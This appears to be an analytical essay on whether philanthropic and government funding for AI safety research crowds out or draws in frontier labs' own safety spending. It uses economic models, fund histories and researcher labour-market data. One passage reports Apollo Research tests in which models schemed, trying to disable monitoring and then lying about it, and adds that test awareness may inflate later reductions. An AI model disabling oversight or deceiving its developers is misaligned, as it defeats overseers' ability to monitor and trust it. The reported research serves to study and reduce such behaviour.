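The first visit began on 29 July, and the report came out on 26 August. If all three investigators worked full time for those four weeks, at an invented cost of $1 million a year each, their time cost about $230,000. That is far less than the $4 million to $15 million that outside experts guessed OpenAI had spent on compute to investigate the break-in. OpenAI also ran its own investigation and published a report. So donors can't have saved it much money, even if it would otherwise have hired consultants to do the same work.

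OpenAI may have gained more in reputation. It could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, except where noted in its report, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. On the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for allowing an independent investigation.

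The best defense of free investigations is that an investigator paid by the lab isn't independent. METR applies the same logic to its donors. According to its page on the giving site Every.org, *METR*, it can't accept donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. This defense is convincing for accident investigations, which are meant to be done by someone outside the lab. It's weaker for routine tests before a release, which a lab needs for its own decisions even if no one outside trusts the results. If labs let evaluators work inside the company permanently, the question of who pays will come up on a much larger scale.

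### Money paid to a lab

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years for general support, so OpenAI could spend the money on anything. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

Restricting the grant to safety research might not have helped much, because money is fungible and the grant could have replaced OpenAI's own safety spending. If OpenAI was already going to spend $6 million a year on safety, it could have used $6 million of each year's $10 million for that and moved its own money to something else. Only the remaining $4 million would have had to pay for new safety work. A restriction makes a lab do more safety work only when the grant is larger than what the lab would have spent on safety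 anyway, and a grant that large is now very hard to make to a lab with billions of dollars.

OpenAI was much smaller in 2017, a nonprofit that spent roughly $30 million that year, so the grant covered about a third of a year's costs. In 2024, OpenAI said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far less than the $1 billion its backers had pledged in 2015. An organization that short of money probably used the grant to do more of everything, including capability research. The grant may also have displaced other donations by giving OpenAI less reason to press its backers for the rest of their pledges, just as some charities cut their fundraising after winning grants. There doesn't seem to be any public evidence on this.

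A lab that gets stronger also affects its rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A lab's performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *X_p*^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X_s*^*α* / *p*^*θ*

Here *X_p* and *X_s* are the compute a lab uses for performance and safety, and *s* is the odds that the lab doesn't cause a disaster. An *s* of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. *θ* measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of all the labs' performance. The winner gets a prize, but if anyone causes a disaster, there is no prize and every lab may also suffer a loss.

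Giving labs more compute doesn't always make them safer. If *α* and *β* are 0.5 and *θ* is 1.5, a lab that quadruples both kinds of compute doubles its performance, but its odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1. If *θ* is 0.5 instead, the odds rise to about 12.7 to 1. When the labs are identical, cheaper compute for everyone makes the world safer only if *θ* is less than *α*/*β*.

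Jensen and colleagues then subsidize one lab's compute. A huge subsidy makes everybody safer, because the rivals can barely compete and the lab can concentrate on safety, but a smaller one can increase the risk. Subsidizing a lab that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors usually helps, but if the lab takes it only somewhat more seriously, the subsidy often makes things worse. When safety gets much harder as performance improves, it's better to subsidize the leading lab, since helping a weaker one catch up gives both a reason to cut corners on safety.

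In 2017, OpenAI was younger than DeepMind and far behind it, and it's debatable how much more safety-conscious it was. The grant therefore looks like one of the harmful cases. But $30 million was small compared with what Google could spend, and the model is about cheaper compute, not cash. Labs in the model can buy as much compute as they want at the going price, so an unrestricted gift of cash wouldn't change their choices. Cash would matter only to a lab that was short of money, as OpenAI was.

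A grant could also help a new competitor survive. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn of firms racing to develop AI with human-level general abilities. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, as more firms enter, each firm in the model spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. A grant that keeps one lab in the race could therefore reduce the share that the others spend on safety. However, OpenAI would probably have survived without Open Philanthropy, so this is a stronger argument against funding a new lab than against funding OpenAI.

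Supporters of the 2017 grant can reply that a board seat gave Open Philanthropy some say over the rest of OpenAI's budget. If the seat had shifted even a small part of OpenAI's later spending toward safety, it would have been worth far more than $30 million. But Karnofsky left the board in 2021 and OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in 2024, so any influence the grant gave Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have lasted. It's impossible to know what OpenAI would have done without him.

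### Safety gains spent on speed

A lab could keep its safety budget unchanged and still cancel out the benefit of outside research by taking more risks. Economists call this risk compensation. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a 1975 study by Peltzman found that drivers largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. The post's AI example is training on human feedback, which makes models more reliable and may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

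The post models a single lab that does no safety work of its own, so there is nothing for outside work to crowd out. The lab chooses its level of capabilities, *C*, after outsiders have done an amount *S* of safety work. It wants to make this as large as possible:

*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

The first part is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which falls as capabilities grow and rises with safety work. The second part is what the lab gets if all goes well. The number *k* is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if that is negative. The table shows the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when the lab makes that choice.

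| Outside safety work (*S*) | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1, and *C* can't go above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 37% | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 37% | 38% | 90% |

When *k* is zero, the lab uses every improvement in safety to build something more powerful, and the risk never changes. When *k* is 1, outside safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because the lab builds nothing until there is enough safety work to make the technology worth the danger. Similarly, if planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

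But planes eventually became very safe, because there is a limit to what anyone gains by flying recklessly. The last column adds such a limit. Once the lab has pushed capabilities as far as it can or wants to, all further safety work reduces the risk. So the model's worst predictions hold only if there is always more to gain from more powerful AI. That assumption is arguably closer to the truth for AI than for planes, at least for now.

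Whether the lab judges the safety work correctly also matters. Suppose *k* is zero and *S* is really 1, but the lab has read some overconfident papers and thinks it's 2. It chooses capabilities of 2 instead of 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe drops from 37% to about 14%. A funder who pays for research that looks better than it is could therefore raise the risk of catastrophe without displacing any lab spending.

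One reader objects in the comments on the post that people at labs may want similar things to safety researchers and just disagree with them about the facts. If so, both groups would value outside work that lets a lab build better AI at the same level of risk. That's a fair point, but such work still doesn't achieve what a funder wanted if they paid for it to lower the risk.

Competition usually makes risk compensation worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, in which companies trade off safety against performance. If a breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer and every company learns about it, each can take more risk to get ahead of the others, and their systems can end up as dangerous as before.

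*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* doesn't model outside research directly, but we can represent it as an increase in *A*, the effectiveness of safety compute. Take two identical labs with *α* and *β* of 0.5 and *θ* of 1, and assume that they lose only the prize in a disaster. If each starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the model implies that each puts 20% of its compute into safety. If outside research then doubled *A* and the labs changed nothing, the chance that at least one causes a disaster would fall from 19% to about 10%.

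Instead, in the model, each lab cuts its safety compute by about 29% and raises its performance compute by about 17%. Its safety share falls to about 13%, and the chance of a disaster falls only to about 13%. The labs' response, a mix of crowding out and risk compensation, wipes out roughly 30% of the benefit. The numbers are invented, but they show that outside research can be well worth funding even when it causes labs to spend much less on safety.

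Trager's group also found cases where risk goes up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that race to deploy a risky technology. When the countries aren't already deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer has less effect than expected or even backfires, because the countries become willing to use them. But Modeling Cooperation says that in the model for companies, total risk rises only under two restrictive assumptions. The safety improvement has to work equally well at every level of performance, and a particular formula has to decide who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

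Companies already pushing performance as far as they can have no room to take more risk, so every improvement in safety reduces the overall risk. Oddly, this implies that outside safety research helps most when labs don't care about safety. When labs care somewhat, small improvements may only encourage them to take more risk, and only a large breakthrough is sure to reduce the overall risk. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself makes higher performance achievable. Methods for getting AI systems to follow instructions probably do, and labs would then again offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk.

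The level of danger could also determine whether labs race at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Outside research that lowered the shared risk could in principle restart a race that labs had stopped out of fear.

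There is some evidence that people in a race pay more attention to their rivals than to the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option paid more immediately and moved them forward faster, but it raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind drove participants to take risks. If labs behave the same way, a free safety method that helps all of them equally wouldn't change who is behind, so it would tempt them to take risks less than the models predict. But companies with billions of dollars at stake may not act like people in an experiment.

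Some safety research raises the cost of safety by showing that models need more tests or stricter safeguards before release. Without a law requiring these measures, careful labs might adopt them and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them and take the lead. Outside research would then have increased the careful labs' safety spending, which is crowding in, but the world could still become more dangerous because the labs that spend the least on safety would be building the most advanced models.

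## How could outside money draw lab spending in?

When careful labs adopt stricter tests because of outside research, they spend more on safety. Outside money could also lead a lab to contribute to someone else's research fund, do safety work that used to be too expensive, investigate an alarming discovery, or assign staff to help outside evaluators. Nobody appears to have measured a crowd-out rate for any of these. The evidence is mostly announcements by labs and their partners, which show that a lab spent something but rarely what it would have spent otherwise.

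A lab's gift to an outside fund counts as lab spending, but it doesn't necessarily mean the lab is doing more research itself. The lab can announce a gift of several million dollars in the same year that it shrinks its alignment team, and the gift could even come out of that team's budget.

### Joining a fund that others started

The clearest case of labs joining a public fund is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it started on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The first backers included British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Researchers could get grants of up to £1 million, a share of up to £5 million in AWS cloud computing credits, or venture capital investment for commercial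 ideas.

The government didn't say how much Anthropic was contributing. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes the support from both AWS and Anthropic as computing resources. Credits like these usually cost the giver less than their face value, since cloud computing prices include a profit. But a company short of compute also loses what its customers would have paid for the same capacity.

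OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, along with several smaller backers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new money at £12 million and the total at £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the increase. Microsoft's share is not public.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If all £27 million went to those projects, the grants averaged about £450,000. One went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building an AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Labs probably wouldn't have funded either project, so the grants are unlikely to have displaced much lab spending.

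A third grant could lead labs to spend more, though perhaps not on alignment. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and they hope to use it to steer models toward safer behavior. They will also check whether a related change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, labs will have a good reason to develop the method, but they might pay for that work from their capability budgets.

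**Was OpenAI's money new?** The best argument that public money drew in OpenAI's is that the British government had already paid to find good projects, which takes specialist staff and months of reviewing. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the institute's grantmaking process and its pool of reviewed proposals as reasons for choosing it. OpenAI's $7.5 million (the same £5.6 million) paid for more projects from that pool, roughly 12 at the average size. Without the fund, OpenAI would have needed to run its own competition to get the same result.

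If OpenAI's £5.6 million gift was entirely new spending, drawn in by the other £21.4 million in the fund, the crowd-out rate would be about minus 26 pence per pound. It could be further below zero, because the £21.4 million includes money from Microsoft, and possibly from Anthropic and AWS, that isn't outside funding as defined here. But the rate would be zero if OpenAI would otherwise have spent the £5.6 million on another grant program of its own, or if the money came out of the budget for its own alignment researchers. In the second case, OpenAI's own research would have shrunk by £5.6 million.

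OpenAI hasn't said where the money came from and published no alignment budget for the years before or after. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from the British science ministry (DSIT), OpenAI's Mia Glaese says the gift "complements our internal alignment work". OpenAI also wrote that labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry. That would be a good reason to pay for such research if it was never going to do it, but also to stop doing some of it once others are.

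The $7.5 million gift was small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI's safety budget is unknown, but by the rough estimates given earlier, Anthropic may have spent between $270 million and $540 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the gift would pay for roughly two and a half to five days. So even if it was entirely new money, it could not have made up for a small cut in a large lab's own work. Tom Quinn, writing in the trade press when OpenAI and Microsoft joined, asked whether safety investment could keep pace with the industry's growth.

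The labs' money also hasn't led to a regular program so far. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of *The Alignment Project* for that summer. By August, UK AISI had written on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

A much larger sum has since gone into independent alignment research without any lab money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder, but Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results. Resolution brings together researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and another group, Timaeus. There is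 no public evidence that the institute dropped the second round because of their move.

**Who chooses the projects** also matters. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the quality of the team. Applicants didn't have to show that the work would go undone without a grant. For the Challenge Fund, a separate program with smaller grants, UK AISI's *Grants* does ask for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding".

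The Alignment Project's backers can also score applications by their own criteria. A lab could use that right to favor projects it already wanted done and let the other backers share the cost. Its gift would then partly replace its own research budget. OpenAI says its funding does not influence the selection process, so this is more a risk in the program's design than a criticism of OpenAI's gift.

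### What happened to earlier funds

In December 2023, two years before it joined the Alignment Project, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant program "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, according to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Applicants could ask for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for living costs. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline and didn't require experience in alignment.

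OpenAI didn't say how much of the $10 million was Schmidt's. If he paid a large part, the program might not have happened without him, and his money would have drawn OpenAI's in. But OpenAI might have been ready to fund the program alone, in which case his money crowded out some of its spending.

Five months later, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, whose leaders had helped launch the $10 million in grants. The grants probably had nothing to do with that decision, but the two events show that a lab's outside giving is a poor guide to its commitment to its own research.

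The AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with support from both labs and donors. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters, along with the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum is an industry nonprofit that those four companies founded. Because the labs and donors joined at about the same time, we can't tell whether the donors attracted the labs or the reverse.

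The fund also hasn't visibly grown. The Forum said it had more than $10 million at the start and was still using that figure in December 2025, when Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported a second round of grants, just over $5 million for 11 groups. The remaining money is meant for narrow projects that address urgent problems. If the labs had come to see the fund as a good substitute for their own work, or a good complement to it, you would expect them to have added money by then.

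An early rule made the fund less likely to displace much lab spending. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, researchers could only study models that companies had already deployed, so they couldn't do the tests that a lab needs before it releases a model. The rule also made it unlikely that labs would have to spend much on supporting the research, since outsiders can study a deployed model without the company's help.

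| Fund | Start | Size | Lab money | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | more than $10 million | From four companies, shares not stated | Second round in December 2025, with the remainder for narrow projects |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | From OpenAI, with an unstated share from Eric Schmidt | OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024 |
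| Alignment Project | July 2025 | more than £15 million, later £27 million | £5.6 million from OpenAI, up to £5 million in AWS credits, other amounts not stated | No similar program expected in 2026 |

Funds like these may attract money that labs would not pool on their own. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that labs worry about antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can cooperate. The possibility of a lawsuit may deter them from joint safety research even if it is legal. Giving to a fund that someone else manages carries less of that risk. In the earlier model, labs would spend almost five times as much on safety if they could make a binding agreement, so an outsider who makes cooperation easier could increase safety spending by much more than they contribute.

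But a lab that gives to the Alignment Project hasn't agreed to anything about its own budget, and the published figures don't show what Anthropic or Microsoft gave. Antitrust law also hasn't stopped all direct cooperation between labs. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead thinks direct work between labs can go deeper than an intermediary's programs because the companies can make binding commitments and exchange technical expertise.

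### Tools that make safety work cheaper

The UK institute also gives labs free software. Inspect, which it released in 2024, handles the routine parts of testing an AI model, such as giving the model a task, letting it use tools in a closed environment, and recording and scoring what it does. Researchers would otherwise have to write this software themselves or adapt somebody else's.

Labs do use Inspect. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool built on Inspect that uses AI agents to search for bad behavior in other models. So public money paid for part of the foundation of a lab's own alignment research. Anthropic could have built Petri on something else, though, and might then have spent more on Petri.

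Whether a free tool raises a lab's spending depends on how many more tests the lab runs once each test is cheaper. Suppose a test costs a lab $100,000, including $60,000 for software that Inspect could replace. The lab runs 50 tests a year and spends $5 million. With the free tool, each test costs $40,000.

| Tests the lab now runs | Lab's spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2 million | −$3 million |
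| 100 | $4 million | −$1 million |
| 125 | $5 million | none |
| 200 | $8 million | +$3 million |

The lab's spending goes up only if it runs more than two and a half times as many tests. That seems unlikely for the standard tests a lab runs to meet its own safety rules, because the rules determine how many it needs. It's more plausible for open-ended research like Petri, where a lab can always look for more kinds of bad behavior.

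The crowd-out rate is a poor way to judge a tool like this. If the software cost the government $2 million and five labs each saved $3 million while running the same 50 tests, the rate would be 750%, even though the labs and the government together would spend $13 million less on the same testing. Any harm would come from how the labs used their savings.

Outside funders could also raise lab spending by paying for tests of dangerous capabilities. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, a set of hacking tests, and Anthropic has reported Cybench scores for its own models. Labs' safety rules require stronger safeguards once a model becomes good enough at hacking, so a test that costs almost nothing to run can show a lab that it has to spend millions. But labs also have their own hacking tests and would probably have found out anyway, so free tests are most likely to have this effect on smaller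 companies that wouldn't have written their own.

### Discoveries that create work

Outside researchers can also alert a lab to a problem it wasn't working on, or make the problem too public to ignore. In December 2024, Apollo Research, an independent group that started with philanthropic grants, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sometimes schemed in its tests. When Apollo gave a model a goal that conflicted with its developers' goals, the model might try to switch off a monitoring system and then lie about it.

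In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published joint work on reducing scheming. OpenAI trained two of its models to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The research needed OpenAI's models, compute and staff, so a lab spent its own resources on a problem that an independent group had demonstrated. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the models also became more likely to recognize that they were being tested.

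This is probably better evidence of crowding in than any of the gifts, because the work happened inside the lab. But OpenAI had given Apollo early access to its o1 model for the 2024 tests, so it was already interested in studying scheming before the results came out. It could have started similar research without Apollo, perhaps a little later.

It's also possible that OpenAI moved people from other alignment projects. If a lab has 100 alignment researchers and moves ten of them onto scheming, outside research has changed what the lab studies without changing what it spends. An announcement about the new project would look the same whether the lab added researchers or reassigned them, so you would need to know how many people worked on alignment before and after.

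Labs have the best access to their own models, so they will often know about a problem before outsiders publish it. Anthropic, for example, already knew of similar cases when the UK institute reported on Mythos 5. Outside findings may therefore matter most when a lab knows about a problem but hasn't decided to pay for a solution. A published result gives the lab's safety staff evidence to show their managers, and gives customers and governments a reason to ask questions.

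### Scrutiny that takes up staff and compute

Outside evaluators need lab staff to set up their access to a model, answer their questions and check their reports for confidential information. They also use the lab's compute. On the earlier figures for METR's Hugging Face investigation, which include invented salaries, OpenAI contributed about $1.70 in credits for each dollar of outside labor, not counting its employees' time. The credits presumably cost OpenAI less than their face value, but funding for scrutiny may still draw in more lab resources per dollar than any other kind of outside funding.

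These resources aren't the same as alignment research, however. If the employees who help evaluators come from the lab's safety team, the team does less research. Suppose donors pay $10 million for 20 evaluators to work inside a lab, and the lab assigns five safety researchers to support them at a cost of $1 million each. If the lab hires five replacements, its spending rises by $5 million and the crowd-out rate is minus 50 cents per donated dollar. If it doesn't, its spending stays the same and five fewer people do safety research.

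This question will soon matter more. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs let third-party evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Neither company appears to have said publicly who will pay the evaluators or how many there will be.

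If the evaluators follow METR's policy of refusing payment from labs, donors or taxpayers will have to pay them, and the labs will contribute only access, compute and staff time. If labs pay, their spending rises by the full cost, but the evaluators become less independent. A lab might also use embedded evaluators in place of some of its own reviewers. This crowding out would be hard to notice because the number of people checking the lab's work might still go up.

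It's also uncertain how much outside money contributed to these commitments. Years of donations and government funding built the groups that can do this work, and without those groups the labs would have had few evaluators to let in. But the commitments came two months after the Hugging Face attack, which gave both companies a strong reason to reassure the public regardless of who had funded the evaluators.

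Labs can also limit outside testers' access to their models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the UK institute tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In a letter published in September 2026, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October, the British AI minister said the institute was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

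While a model is off limits to outside testers, giving them more money can't make the lab spend anything on helping them test it. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government plans to give the institute an additional £120 million, almost twice its annual budget. If labs let the institute test more models in more depth, the labs will have to provide more staff and compute. If they don't, much of the new money will have to go to work that the institute can do without them.

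## Does outside money add researchers or raise their price?

The UK's AISI will have to hire people however it spends its extra £120 million. It says it has already recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If few people can do good alignment research, a well-funded new employer mostly moves them between organizations and raises their salaries. A lab that keeps its budget the same then gets less research. The crowd-out rate doesn't capture this because it measures a lab's spending, not how many researchers it has.

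Nobody appears to have measured the effect in alignment. The best evidence comes from American physicists and engineers.

### What happened to scientists' pay

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) examines how much US government research money ends up as higher pay. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. The paper compares scientists' wages in the Current Population Survey, a regular government survey of households, with changes in federal R&D spending. During the defense build-up of 1980 to 1984, that spending rose 11% relative to GDP. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer, 2001) reports that Goolsbee's estimates imply this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

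*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, got no such raises in those years. This makes it less likely that something else raised the other engineers' pay.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research money achieves may be 30 to 50% too high, and that the money crowds out research at companies that receive none of it. In his example, government money pushes up the wages a computer maker has to pay its electrical engineers. A lab would be in much the same position if foundations started hiring large numbers of alignment researchers.

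Romer points out that this problem is separate from the usual worry about additionality. If the number of scientists is fixed, all the extra money goes into pay, even when each subsidy dollar leads companies to spend another dollar of their own. One company can hire more scientists only by taking them from another.

The number of researchers can grow over time. Freeman and Salzman describe a model in which higher pay attracts students, who take years to finish their training. By the time they graduate, there may be too many of them, so pay falls and fewer students enroll. Engineering was the classic example. The rise in pay that Goolsbee describes should therefore be largest in the first few years after funding increases.

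Later research is mixed. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of what companies pay their R&D staff. Between 1997 and 2004, a 10% increase in the covered share (from, say, 20% to 22%) raised those workers' pay by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. But this shows how companies shared a tax break with their own staff, not how they change pay when another employer is hiring.

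Fieldhouse and Mertens found stronger reasons for optimism in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They classified every significant postwar change in the R&D budgets of five federal agencies, and found that more nondefense money led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run. That couldn't have happened if all the money had gone into pay. Both results can be true if pay absorbs much of the money at first and new scientists arrive later. But the first few years matter most to people who expect extremely powerful AI within that time.

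### How a lab can spend more and employ fewer people

Total spending on researchers is their number times their average pay. The elasticity of supply, *ε*, is the percentage by which their number rises when pay rises by 1%. If *ε* is constant, total spending is proportional to

pay^(1 + *ε*)

Suppose total spending rises by 10%. If *ε* is 0.5, pay rises by about 6.6% and the number of researchers by about 3.2%. If *ε* is 2, pay rises by about 3.2% and the number of researchers by about 6.6%. For small increases, the share of new money that buys extra researchers is *ε*/(1 + *ε*), or a third in the first case and two thirds in the second. The rest raises the pay of people already in the field.

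In a hypothetical field, 600 researchers each earn $500,000. Labs employ half of them for $150 million, and outside funders pay for the other half. The outside funders then add $30 million, enough to hire 60 more people at the old salary, while the labs keep spending $150 million. The table gives rounded results for different elasticities.

| Elasticity of supply | Change in pay | Researchers at labs | Researchers paid for by outside funders | Total |
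|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed number) | +10% | 273 | 327 | 600 |
| 0.5 | +6.6% | 282 | 338 | 619 |
| 2 | +3.2% | 291 | 349 | 639 |
| Unlimited | none | 300 | 360 | 660 |

The crowd-out rate is zero in every row, since the labs haven't cut their budgets. But unless the supply of researchers is unlimited, the labs employ fewer of them. At a supply elasticity of 0.5, the outside groups gain about 38 researchers and the labs lose about 18.

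If the labs spend $5 million more to hold on to their staff, pay rises by 7.6% in total and the labs employ 288 people, 12 fewer than they started with. Measured in dollars, this is crowding in, because the labs spend 17 cents more for each outside dollar. To keep all 300 people, the labs would have to spend about $14.5 million more. Their accounts would then show that each outside dollar had drawn in 48 cents of lab money, although no lab had hired an additional person.

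The example treats all researchers as equally good and equally willing to move, which is false. It also assumes that outside money creates new demand for researchers instead of training new ones. If training programs instead made 10% more people available at any level of pay, and total spending on salaries stayed the same, then at an elasticity of 0.5 the number of researchers would rise by 6.6% and pay would fall by 6.2%. Romer's main argument about science policy is that the US spent decades subsidizing companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would supply them.

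### How many alignment researchers there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. The same author had estimated about 300 in 2022. A curve fitted to the 2025 data gives growth of 21% a year. The doubling suggests faster growth, partly because the newer count includes organizations that the older one missed.

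The author looked at each organization's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then intuitively guessed how many researchers it had. The fitted curve also assumes that every organization has always been its current size, so it overstates past numbers and understates growth. Commenters thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were low, and one suggested that the whole count could be short by 50 to 100%. Another estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If so, alignment researchers are a shrinking share of AI researchers.

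None of this shows how elastic the supply of researchers is, because many people join the field out of worry about AI, whatever the pay. Goolsbee's figures give a very rough guide. If total spending on each group rose by the same 11% as federal R&D, his estimates imply an elasticity of about 0.7 for physicists and about 1.1 for aeronautical engineers. Supply could be more elastic in alignment, since a good machine learning researcher can move into it without another degree.

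The answer also depends on which researchers you mean, and newcomers are plentiful. MATS, a nonprofit fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers for its summer 2026 program, according to a MATS analysis of its selection process. Cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. Many of the rejected applicants may not have been suitable, but with so many applying, a funder could add places without raising pay.

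Experienced people are harder to find. MATS has about 100 mentors for each group of 120 fellows, so a bigger program needs nearly as many new mentors as new fellows. Coefficient Giving recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that a lack of talent was one of the things that held back its early grants on AI risk. Peter Favaloro, one of its grantmakers, wrote in an undated forum comment that his colleagues had been surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund technical projects they found. But he also blamed a shortage of grantmakers, which is a different problem.

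### Training people whom labs hire

MATS runs on philanthropic money, and many of its mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS says its summer 2026 fellows received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and a research manager. It has since moved to three fellowships a year. It also says it has supported more than 500 researchers, and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security.

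It's unclear how many MATS alumni work at labs. In the 2025 alumni survey, the share linked to a frontier lab ranges from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. But MATS doesn't define the category, some cohorts have only four to six respondents, and the same people can also count as working at a safety organization. The survey was also voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. It seems safe to say only that a MATS fellowship often leads to a lab job.

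When a lab hires a fellow it would otherwise have found and trained itself, donors have paid a cost that the lab would have paid. Suppose training costs donors $50,000 a person, the lab saves the same amount on each such hire, and a researcher costs the lab $500,000 a year. The lab's alignment spending would rise overall as long as more than one in eleven of the fellows it hired filled a post that wouldn't otherwise have existed, because a new post adds ten times as much spending in a year as the lab saves on a fellow it would have trained. Crowding in would probably work this way if trained people affect labs as they affected companies in the study by Arora and colleagues.

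The calculation assumes that the new posts are in alignment. In a 2024 analysis, MATS reported that two alumni were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, though one described the job as both alignment and pretraining. A few cases like these don't show that the program mainly supplies capability researchers.

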